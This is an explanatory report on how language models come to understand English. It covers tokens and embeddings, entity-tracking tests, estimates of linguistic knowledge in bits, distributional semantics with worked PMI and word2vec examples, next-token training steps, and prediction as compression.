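# How language models learn to understand English from text

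## What a model must learn in order to understand English

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Language models power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They start as networks of random numbers, and after training they can answer questions about English sentences that nobody had written before. They learn most of their English by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. English consists largely of conventions, which a learner has to get from somewhere. This is the basis for a claim that programs that evolve only by copying themselves could never come to understand English, because they would never encounter it.

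### The parts of a language model

Someone who knows English and reads "so long and thanks for" will expect "all" or "the" next, and is unlikely to expect "of". The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses this phrase to show what a language model computes. In the example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and computes a new set. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

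A model predicts tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Most common English words are single tokens, but a twelve-word German title by Einstein, another of the textbook's examples, comes to 27. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, the number of different words in a corpus, the body of text on which developers train a model, rises slightly faster than the square root of the corpus's length. Any fixed list of words would therefore miss some, whereas a list of pieces can spell out words absent from the training text. An algorithm compiles the list beforehand from the statistics of letter sequences. The list for Solar Open, a model from the South Korean company Upstage, has 196,608 entries, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

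*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes the next steps. The program uses each token's number to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for the token in all later calculations. In Olmo 3, an open model, the vector has 4,096 numbers in the version with 7 billion parameters and 5,120 in the version with 32 billion (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. The program then uses the vector in the last position to compute a score for every token on its list, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

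A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its embeddings and layers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The parameters start out random. *FFNNs for Classification and Language Modeling* (Downey, 2024), a set of lecture slides, lists the initial weights among the sources of randomness in training. At first, the vector for "dog" is no closer to the vector for "puppy" than to the vector for "seven", except by chance. Training then repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable.

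### What counts as comprehension

A program could predict words fairly well without understanding much, so "understand" needs a definition that can be tested. In this report, a reader understands English to the extent that its responses to new sentences depend correctly on what those sentences mean. Philosophers dispute whether understanding also requires some contact with the things words refer to, and this definition leaves that question open.

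Someone who understands the sentence "Anna lent Ben her bike" can say that Ben now has the bike and that Anna probably expects it back. Swapping the two names changes who has the bike and who expects it back, although the words are the same. The reader can also draw these conclusions from "Priya lent Tomasz her telescope", or from a sentence with an invented object, "Priya lent Tomasz her gallel". A program that had only stored sentences and their answers would have no basis for answering questions about these new sentences.

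Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, ran a test of this kind. They generated short stories in which a character tidies her room and moves keys, letters or scarves between a box, a bag, a drawer and a basket. The models then had to favour one of two continuations, in which the character takes the object either from where it really is or from a wrong place. Guessing gives 50%. In the Pythia family of models, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. People who read the stories under time pressure and made the equivalent choice scored 79.3%, though they were not given the hardest level that the models faced. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with nonsense words such as "gallel", or with absurd ones such as a volcano or justice, accuracy stayed within 3 percentage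 points, even though the models rated the nonsense stories at least 10<sup>17</sup> times less probable than the ordinary ones. Their success therefore cannot depend on knowing that keys tend to be in boxes. The stories were only a few sentences long, and Drożdż and Heilbron do not claim that the models follow longer texts as well as people do.

A right answer also doesn't show how a model reached it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of models as they processed stories in which objects come and go. They found that the models gathered the relevant facts all at once, at the last token, when the question was clear, instead of keeping a running record and updating it with each sentence. When an object was removed, the models used a crude marker that suppressed it everywhere, and Tang and colleagues used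 this finding to correctly predict several kinds of mistake. Comprehension in the working sense therefore comes in degrees, and a model can have a good deal of it while failing systematically on certain sentences.

### Abilities that any language demands

Understanding the sentence about the bike requires some abilities that aren't specific to English. One is keeping track of word order, without which "Anna lent Ben" and "Ben lent Anna" would mean the same thing. This is hard for people because speech goes by so fast. Speakers produce five or six syllables a second, but people can hold only four to seven unrelated items in memory, so listeners must keep grouping what they hear into larger units, according to *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*. A model has the whole text available, so it doesn't face this time pressure, but it still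 has to use the order.

Those larger units nest inside one another. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, give two three-word examples, "Bill met John" and "Jill's sister cried". "Met" belongs with "John" in the first, and "Jill's" belongs with "sister" in the second. A reader who grouped the words in the second wrongly would think that Jill cried.

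A model must also learn to resolve reference, which means working out which expressions refer to the same thing. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a news item calls one woman "Victoria Chen", "CFO of Megabucks Banking", "her" and "the 38-year-old", and a reader has to recognize that these are all the same person. In the sentence about the bike, "her" most naturally refers to Anna.

A listener could do all of this perfectly and still not understand a word of English. The world has about 7,000 languages, and each has its own way of marking who did what. English puts the lender before the verb, forms most past tenses with "-ed", and uses the "-s" of "reads" to show both present time and a singular third-person subject. In Cantonese almost every word is a single unit of meaning, whereas Koryak, a language of the Kamchatka peninsula, can express "I sewed a lot of yurt covers in the middle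 of a night" in one word. Even in French, a close neighbour of English, the bike sentence works differently. It is "Anna a prêté son vélo à Ben", where "son" agrees with "vélo" and would be the same if the lender were a man, so it lacks the hint that an English reader takes from "her".

### Why "dog" and not "chien"

The largest set of conventions is the vocabulary. Nothing about a dog makes "dog" its name rather than "chien", and English speakers say "dog" because other English speakers do. Linguists call this the arbitrariness of the sign and associate it with the early twentieth-century Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. The review *Forms, Mechanisms, and Roles of Iconicity in Spoken Language* gives an older argument that if the properties of things determined their names, there would be only one language.

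Some English words, however, have forms that hint at their meanings. *Is un stylo sharper than une épée?* points out that the word "ding" starts abruptly and fades away, much as the sound does. In words like "glitter" and "glimmer", "gl-" is associated with shininess, though *IconicITA* observes that no natural reason links that sequence of sounds to light. Linguists now place words on a range from clearly motivated by meaning to wholly arbitrary. Such hints might help a newcomer to guess, but they would not be enough to read much of an English newspaper.

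A learner therefore cannot work out the word "dog" by thinking about dogs. It needs evidence of how a community uses the word, and that evidence can be measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Mollica and Piantadosi imagine a learner born with 40,000 concepts that only has to find out which of 40,000 words goes with each. The number of possible matchings is 40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 × ... × 1. Identifying the right matching takes 553,809 bits, of which the first correct pairing supplies about 15.

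### How much there is to know

That figure is the lower bound for word meanings in a wider estimate of what an English-speaking adult has learned about the language. The method is a rough calculation in the style of the physicist Enrico Fermi, meant to get the order of magnitude right. For each kind of knowledge Mollica and Piantadosi compare the learner's uncertainty before and after learning. If *R* is what the learner has to find out and *D* the evidence received, the information gained is

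ΔH = H[*R*] − H[*R*|*D*],

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits.

| Kind of knowledge | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

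They assume 50 sounds at 15 bits each, the information needed to locate a sound on acoustic scales such as pitch and the timing of the voice. For word forms, they assume a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, towards the low end of the 30,000 to 100,000 words that Jurafsky and Martin report for young American adults. A statistical model that predicts each sound in a word from the previous three needs an average of 16 bits to identify a word. That number was still falling steeply as the model used more of the preceding sounds, so they estimate 10 bits per word. To measure knowledge of word frequency, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common. The answers were right 76.6% of the time, which they calculate is about what one would expect from someone who sorts words into four frequency classes. Distinguishing four classes takes 2 bits per word.

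The syntax figure comes from counting the ways to group the words of a sentence into nested pairs. Three words allow two groupings, which is one bit. "Anna lent Ben her bike" has five words and allows 14, or 3.8 bits. The total for 111 textbook sentences, which linguists chose to cover the interesting constructions of English, is 697 bits. This number is a little misleadingly small because it covers only the grouping. It leaves out the knowledge that sentences have a nested structure at all, which every language requires, and the knowledge that Anna is the lender in "Anna lent."

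Meanings account for 96% of the total, and the estimate for them is the least certain because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning is. Mollica and Piantadosi picture all possible meanings as a cloud of radius *R* in a space of *N* dimensions, and the meaning of one word as a small cloud of radius *r* inside it. Learning the word narrows the uncertainty from the large cloud to the small one, which by their formula takes (*N*/2) log<sub>2</sub>(*R*/*r*) bits. They estimated the two radii from the distances between 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and got between half a bit and two bits per dimension. At one bit per dimension, 40,000 words with 300 dimensions each take 12 million bits. The formula seems to give half the correct value. If the radii are standard deviations, as the paper defines them, the usual expression for entropy gives *N* log<sub>2</sub>(*R*/*r*).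 The best guess for meanings would then be 24 million bits, which is still within the upper bound and of the same order of magnitude.

The total of 12.5 million bits leaves out some knowledge, including which words tend to follow which, how sentences in a conversation connect, and what people imply without saying it. These bits amount to about 1.5 megabytes, and a child who learns them over 18 years learns about 1,900 a day.

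This is an estimate of human knowledge, not of the size of a program that understands English. It counts the bits needed to distinguish English from the alternatives, and leaves out both the machinery for using that knowledge and the form in which a brain or a network might store it. Actual models are far larger. The smaller Olmo 3 has more than 500 parameters for each of these bits. Its developers pretrained it on 5.93 trillion tokens, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates at about 23.7 terabytes, or about 15 million times the human figure. Much of that text is repetitive or is about the world rather than the language.

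A child also has eyes and hands, and people who point at dogs while saying "dog", whereas a language model in its first stage of training has only the text. Its parameters start out random and carry no information about what any word means, so the list of tokens is the only thing specific to English that it starts with. Yet trained models correctly answer questions about lent bikes and misplaced scarves, so they must have acquired a good share of those millions of bits.

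## How the contexts of words reveal their meanings

The distributional hypothesis is the claim that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The American linguist Zellig Harris set it out in his 1954 article "Distributional Structure". In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth proposed similarly that one can know a word by the company it keeps. If they were right, a program can learn something about what "dog" means by recording which words English speakers put near it.

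The hypothesis ought to hold because people mostly use words to talk about a world that has its own structure. People ski in winter, so "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives this example. The pattern can appear even if no sentence states that skiing is a winter sport. It also doesn't depend on the form of the word. If all English speakers had always said "zub" instead of "dog", "zub" would appear near other words as often as "dog" does now.

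### Counting contexts

Suppose that a tiny corpus contains "cat", "dog" and "car" twelve times each, always near one of three verbs.

| | fed | slept | parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| dog | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Each row is a vector of three numbers. The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors. For counts, it runs from 0, when two words share no contexts, to 1, when they occur in the same contexts in the same proportions. For "cat" and "dog" it is

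(6×7 + 5×4 + 1×1) / (√62 × √66) = 63 / 63.97 = 0.98.

For "cat" and "car" it is only 0.26. The calculation separates the animals from the vehicle using the counts alone.

Raw counts work less well in a real corpus, where "the" occurs near almost every noun and so makes all nouns look alike. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word *w* and a context *c* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

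PMI(*w*, *c*) = log<sub>2</sub> [ P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*)) ].

In the toy corpus, "car" accounts for a third of the 36 occurrences and so does "parked". By chance they would meet in a ninth of the cases, which is 4 times. They actually meet 10 times, so their PMI is log<sub>2</sub>(10/4), or about 1.3 bits. "Cat" and "parked" would also meet 4 times by chance but do so only once, which gives −2 bits. The whole table becomes:

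| | fed | slept | parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.36 | 0.58 | −2.00 |
| dog | 0.58 | 0.26 | −2.00 |
| car | −2.22 | −1.74 | 1.32 |

These values average 0.43 bits over all 36 occurrences. This average is the mutual information between noun and verb, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Someone guessing the verb starts with 1.57 bits of uncertainty and has 1.14 bits left after learning the noun.

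Two words that never appear together have a PMI of minus infinity, which is awkward because this is true of most pairs in a large vocabulary. A common remedy is to replace all negative values with zero. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, offer an intuition for why this loses little: people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada", but would hardly think of "desert" as not going with "Canada".

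They also tested how well such tables match human judgement. From 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, they counted how often each pair of words occurred within two places of each other, computed the PMI values, subtracted a constant and set negative results to zero. They then ranked pairs of words by cosine similarity and compared the ranking with people's ratings of how similar the words were. The correlation was 0.72 on one standard list of pairs and 0.69 on another, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This is good support for the distributional hypothesis as a statement about tendencies, since the method uses only nearby words.

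### From counts to short vectors

Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so a full table would have about 36 billion cells. Researchers had been compressing such tables for decades. Latent semantic analysis, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990, starts from counts of how often each word occurs in each document. It then applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the approximation to a table with the smallest squared error for a chosen number of dimensions. Each word ends up with a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers.

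We can compress the toy table by giving "cat" and "dog" the same vector, (1, 0), and "car" the vector (0, 1). The verbs get vectors too: (0.47, −2.22) for "fed", (0.42, −1.74) for "slept" and (−2.00, 1.32) for "parked". Multiplying a noun's vector by a verb's, entry by entry, and adding the results reproduces every PMI value to within about 0.16 bits. This doesn't make such a small table any smaller, but with 1,000 numbers for each word and each context, Levy and Goldberg's table would shrink about 95-fold. Compression also forces similar words to have similar vectors, so if the corpus mentioned vaccinated dogs but never vaccinated cats, a compressed table would still show "vaccinated" as a likely context for "cat".

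Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, produces similar vectors without building a table. It starts by giving every word two vectors of random numbers, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a context. It then goes through the corpus, in effect learning to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random ones. For each real pair, it adjusts the vectors to raise their dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products). It also draws *k* contexts at random (*k* is often between 1 and 15) and adjusts the vectors to lower the word's dot product with each of them.

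Levy and Goldberg worked out where this process settles. Write *x* for the dot product of a word *w* and a context *c*. Word2vec treats σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) as the probability that the pair is real. If #(*w*, *c*) is the number of times the pair occurs and |*D*| the number of pairs in the corpus, the real pairs push *x* upwards with a total force of #(*w*, *c*) σ(−*x*). The random pairs push it down with a force of *k* #(*w*) #(*c*) σ(*x*) / |*D*|. Since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) equals e<sup>*x*</sup>, the two forces balance when

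*x* = log [ #(*w*, *c*) |*D*| / (#(*w*) #(*c*)) ] − log *k*.

The first term is the PMI, here with natural logarithms. With one random context per real pair, the dot product of "car" and "parked" would settle at log 2.5, or 0.92, the same quantity as the 1.3 bits above in different units. Word2vec therefore implicitly factorizes the PMI table, shifted by a constant. It finds two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose product is that shifted table.

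Strictly, this proof works only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell, which they never are in practice. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) reaches the same factorization without that assumption. It still left open which of the many possible compressed versions word2vec learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a slightly simplified word2vec that behaves much like the original. The target of their version is

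*M*(*i*, *j*) = [P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*)] / ½[P(*i*, *j*) + P(*i*)P(*j*)],

the relative difference between how often two words meet and how often they would by chance. It is close to the PMI for most pairs, but for pairs that never meet it is −2 instead of minus infinity. They proved that training from very small random vectors picks up the strongest patterns in this table one at a time, until the vectors have no room for more. When they trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognizable topic.

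### Why analogies become arithmetic

These vectors are best known for their ability to complete analogies, which word2vec is not trained to do. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to the vector for "queen".

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains these analogies by treating each word as a list of attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, each of which affects the word's contexts independently of the others. Suppose that "she" is four times as likely to occur near a feminine word as near its masculine counterpart. Then the PMI of "she" is 2 bits higher with "queen" than with "king", and 2 bits higher with "woman" than with "man". Other contexts have their own ratios, which the logarithm turns into fixed differences. In every column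 of the PMI table, the difference between "king" and "queen" is therefore the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". The differences still match when the table is compressed into vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are attributes.

This account correctly implies that the logarithm matters. Korchinski and colleagues built vectors from the logarithms of Wikipedia's co-occurrence ratios, and these did better on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions than vectors built from the ratios themselves. The account also explains a surprising earlier finding that the analogies still work after removing every sentence in which "king" occurs with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on. An imaginary language with eight yes-or-no attributes and a word for every combination has 256 words, so its co-occurrence table has 65,536 cells. Deleting all the pairs that differ only in gender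 empties 256 of these cells. The vectors barely change, because gender still affects how each word combines with all the others. When Korchinski and colleagues emptied the corresponding cells of the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell only slightly.

Real words don't fit this model so neatly. Their attributes interact, and some words have several meanings, which the model doesn't allow for. In Levy and Goldberg's tests, arithmetic on word2vec's best vectors gave the right answer to 62% of a mixed set of about 19,000 analogy questions, even though the method excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. That is far above chance in a vocabulary of 189,533 words, but the arithmetic still failed more than a third of the time.

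### Months in a circle

Time and place vary continuously, so a list of yes-or-no attributes does not describe them well. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January is as close to December as it is to February. Twelve points must form a ring if the distance between any two depends only on how far apart their months are in this cycle.

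They proved a more exact version of this. Let *t* be a month's position in the year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and suppose that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance at a rate set by a number σ. When there are many evenly spaced words, their vectors consist of pairs of coordinates

*a<sub>n</sub>* cos(π*nt*), *a<sub>n</sub>* sin(π*nt*), with *a<sub>n</sub>* = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²)],

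apart from a common scale. The pair for *n* = 1 goes round a circle once a year. Higher values of *n* go round more often, but in ever smaller circles, so the yearly circle dominates. The same reasoning predicts an open, wavy curve for historical years, which don't repeat, and a rough map for the 48 contiguous US states. Karkada and colleagues found all of these shapes in vectors trained on Wikipedia and also inside large language models, which they compared with the predictions.

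The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from a table of how often 25,000 words appear near each other in Wikipedia. Seasonal words like "ski" supplied the missing information. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. Information about the calendar is spread across the whole vocabulary, so a learner doesn't have to find the few sentences that state it.

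All these proofs concern simple word vectors. They probably apply in part to language models, because next-word prediction also depends on which words occur together. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis toward language models. It describes how concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics, which are the directions along which the data vary most. No one has yet proved such a result for a full-sized language model.

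### What sentence structure adds

The arrangement of nearby words carries information about meaning, in addition to which words they are. Someone who reads "Anna gorped Ben her bike" can guess that gorping is a way of transferring something, because "gave", "lent" and "sent" occur in that pattern. In 1990 the psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that children learn verbs partly in this way, which she called syntactic bootstrapping. She argued that watching the world is not enough, because a parent may say "Let's see if Granny's home!" while reaching for the phone. The clause after "see" is a better clue that the verb has to do with finding something out.

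A 1999 experiment with adults supports her argument. Jane Gillette and colleagues showed people silent videos of mothers playing with their children and asked them to guess the word the mother had said at a certain point. They correctly guessed 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Other participants, who saw only the grammatical frames of the sentences, identified 51.7% of the verbs.

Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, asked whether language models learn verbs in a similar way. Researchers can train models, unlike children, on deliberately damaged text. Zhu and colleagues started with about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children, from a collection called CHILDES. To remove word order, they shuffled each sentence, so that "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "can when cooked eat it's your you supper". To remove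 co-occurrence, they kept the main verb and the sentence structure but replaced the other content words with random words of the same type, which gave "you can eat your one when it's built".

They trained two kinds of small model from scratch on each version, five times each. One kind, based on RoBERTa, learns to fill in missing words, and they tested whether its top choice for a missing verb was the original one. The other, based on GPT-2, predicts the next token, and they tested whether it gave a real sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with a different verb of similar frequency. For example, they replaced "want" with "push" in "if you don't want a new mother you better be good". All the test sentences were in normal English.

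Both kinds of damage made the models worse at verbs, and in both designs shuffling did more harm than replacing words. The effect was larger for verbs about mental states, such as "want", "know" and "think". The GPT-2 models lost 9 percentage points on these after shuffling, compared with 5 on physical verbs such as "push" and "eat". For nouns, however, Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the words that occur with them did more harm than shuffling.

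The noun result matters because it counts against two simpler explanations for the verb result. Shuffling might destroy more information overall, or models trained only on scrambled sentences might do badly on any sentence in the normal order. In either case, we would expect shuffling to be worse for nouns as well. Keeping noun phrases together during the shuffling did not help with verbs, which fits less well with the idea that the number of noun phrases around a verb is an important clue. The tests also measure only whether a model can predict where a verb goes, which Zhu and colleagues take as a stand-in for knowing what the verb means.

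### The limits of one vector per word

Words with different meanings can occur in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold" both occur with "water", "weather" and "soup", so their vectors tend to be close, even though swapping the two words reverses a sentence's meaning. "Cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.98 in the toy table because it has no column for "barked". Adding columns helps, and columns for "ice" or "shiver" would move "cold" away from "hot", but such opposites still share most of their contexts. A high cosine is therefore better evidence that two words name the same kind of thing than that they have the same meaning.

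Words with several meanings cause a different problem. Korchinski and colleagues mention "bank", which can be a business, the side of a river or a verb. In the toy corpus, imagine that "jaguar" refers to the animal half the time and to the car the other half, and that its row is the sum of the rows for "cat" and "car", which is 7, 6 and 11. Its cosine is 0.73 with "cat" and 0.85 with "car", because the row combines both meanings. "May" has the same problem because it is both a month and an auxiliary verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they plotted the circle from the damaged Wikipedia table. Methods such as word2vec can't separate a word's meanings because they give each word a single vector, whereas newer models usually give it a different one in each context, as *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) notes.

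Understanding a sentence takes more than word vectors, even perfect ones. The vectors for "Anna", "lent", "Ben", "her" and "bike" add up to the same total in any order, so a program that only added them could not determine whether Anna or Ben now has the bike.

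## Predicting the next token as the training signal

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts every token of a large corpus from the tokens before it. This task depends on word order, which a sum of word vectors ignores. The text "Anna lent Ben her bike, so the bike is now with" probably continues with "Ben", or with "Anna" if the two names are swapped.

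### One training step

Suppose that the corpus contains "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The program reads "The keys to the cabinet", computes a score *s* for every token on its list and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup>.

In this simplified example, only four tokens could come next. The model gives the highest probability, 0.5, to "is", the verb that would go with "cabinet". It gives "are" 0.3, and "was" and "were" 0.1 each.

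The corpus has "are". The loss for this prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "are", which is −log<sub>2</sub> 0.3, or 1.74 bits. A probability of 1 would have made the loss zero, and a probability near zero would have made it very large. The cross-entropy loss is the average over all *T* predictions in the text:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *x<sub>n</sub>*).

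The program then works out how fast the loss would change if each score rose slightly. With natural logarithms, this gradient is the predicted probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. Moving each score in the opposite direction to its gradient lowers the loss. A step of size 1 adds 0.7 to the score of "are" and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "is".

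| Token | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.279 |
| are | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.555 |
| was | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.083 |
| were | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.083 |

The loss falls from 1.74 to 0.85 bits.

In a real model the program can't set the scores directly, because they are computed from the parameters. Each token's score is the dot product of *h*, the vector in the last position, and the token's output vector *w<sub>i</sub>*. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) derives the gradients for both vectors: (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)*h* for an output vector and Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*p<sub>j</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>*)*w<sub>j</sub>* for *h*, where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome. In the example, the step therefore moves the output vector of "are" towards *h* and that of "is" away from it. The gradient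 for *h* also indicates that *h* should move closer to the output vector of "are".

But *h* is calculated from the layers below, so the program applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, back to the embeddings. This procedure, called backpropagation, also passes through attention, which lets one token's vector draw information from other tokens. Gradient descent then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If drawing more from "keys" and less from "cabinet" would have raised the score of "are", the update shifts the attention parameters that way. One backward pass gives a direction for each of billions of parameters, whereas evolution has to try random changes and keep those that help.

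Each training step combines many predictions. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens for 47,471 steps. Based on the batch sizes they report, each step averaged the corrections from about 590,000 predictions.

Nobody has to label any of this text, because the next token is the right answer. Stanford University's *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, describes models trained this way as self-supervised learners that need only a lot of text. Models that fill in missing words, including some that Zhu and colleagues trained, are encoders. According to slides from Stanford University, encoders can use the words on both sides of a gap, while ordinary language models can use only the words before it. Given "The ___ to the cabinet are on the table",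 an encoder can use "are" as evidence that the missing word is plural. The loss has the same form, but usually only the hidden words count towards it, so the model gets fewer corrections from each passage.

### How a correction reaches other sentences

A model uses the same parameters for every sentence, so correcting one prediction changes others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) measures how a model's confidence on one example changes after it learns from another.

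The formula for the output vectors shows how this works in the simplest case. Suppose that "The books on the shelf" produces the vector *h*′ in its last position. After a step of size η on the output vectors, the score of token *i* in this other sentence changes by

−η (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*) (*h* · *h*′).

If η is 1 and the dot product of the two vectors is 0.8, "are" gains 0.56 and "is" loses 0.4, even though the model has not seen the sentence about the books. If the dot product is zero, nothing changes. Corrections therefore carry over to contexts that the network already represents similarly. This formula leaves out the further effects of changes in the lower layers.

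Some of these effects are harmful. "The key to the cabinets" may also have a similar vector, in which case the same step wrongly makes "are" more likely there. When the corpus continues such a sentence with "is", the gradient pushes the other way. A general preference for "are" lowers the loss on one sentence and raises it on the other, but making the verb depend on the first noun lowers the loss on both. Over many steps, changes that lower the loss across the corpus accumulate, and the rest largely cancel out.

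### What a lower loss requires

Knowledge of grammar would have reduced the model's loss by more than one bit in the cabinet example. Other tokens are hard to predict without other kinds of knowledge.

In the text "Anna lent Ben her bike, and a week later he gave it back to", the next word is very probably "her", but a model can only predict this if it connects "he" with Ben and identifies Anna as the lender. If the next word is "her", a model that gives "her" and "him" a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of 1 bit on this token, while a model that gives "her" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits.

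Facts about the world also help predict the next token. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) uses the example of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A language model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.4, where a method based on simple frequency counts might give it 0.01. The difference in log probability is 5.3 bits.

Predicting the next word can require inference, as in a detective story that reads, "Only the cook and the gardener had keys, and the cook was in Rome that night. The thief must have been the". Both candidates appear in the text, so a model that only repeats a recent noun has no basis for choosing between them. A model that uses the clues to rule out the cook can put nearly all the probability on "gardener".

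Such cases give good reason to expect that lowering the loss will eventually teach a network something about meaning, but they don't guarantee it. The loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the network arrives at them. Tang and colleagues' models, for example, tracked objects through a story using a crude marker that worked only some of the time. Abilities that are rarely needed also have little effect on the average loss. If one token in a thousand required an inference like the one about the gardener, a model that always made it would have an average loss only 0.001 bits lower than one that guessed between two options. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence for any particular ability, so each ability needs its own test.

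### Prediction as compression

The loss also measures how well a model can compress text. In the cabinet example, a sender can divide the line from 0 to 1 into slices, each as wide as one token's probability, with "is" from 0 to 0.5, "are" from 0.5 to 0.8, and so on. To send "are", the sender picks the slice from 0.5 to 0.8, divides it according to the model's probabilities for the following token, and continues this way to the end of the text. The width of the final slice is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens sent. Specifying a number inside that slice takes about as many bits as the sum of the losses, and a receiver with the same model can recover the text from that number.

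Arithmetic coding turns a language model into a compressor, and the compressed length of a text matches the cross-entropy loss used in training, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains. The conversion also works in reverse. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) turned ordinary compressors such as gzip into models that generate data.

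Language models compress English far better than older programs do. *Nacrith* (2026) reports that a compressor built around a small language model needs 0.94 bits per byte for a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia. The conventional compressors in the same comparison needed two to three times as much. The paper also cites 0.664 bits per byte on a larger sample for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. These figures may overstate how well the models compress unseen text, since a model may have seen the same articles in training. They also leave out the size of the model, and Chinchilla is far larger than the sample it compressed. The model's size becomes negligible only when people use it to compress much more text.

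A model can compress data well without understanding it. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, which had trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. A model can evidently exploit regularities in a kind of data it wasn't built for.

### The entropy of English

Even the best predictor can't always be certain of the next character, because writers have choices. The entropy of English is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach. The American mathematician Claude Shannon estimated it in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. In one trial, a person guessed a passage letter by letter, learning the correct letter after each mistake, and got 89 of 129 characters right. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words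 and syllables. The person's knowledge of English had compressed the passage into the corrected letters because, as Shannon pointed out, an identical twin would make the same guesses and could use those letters to reconstruct the rest.

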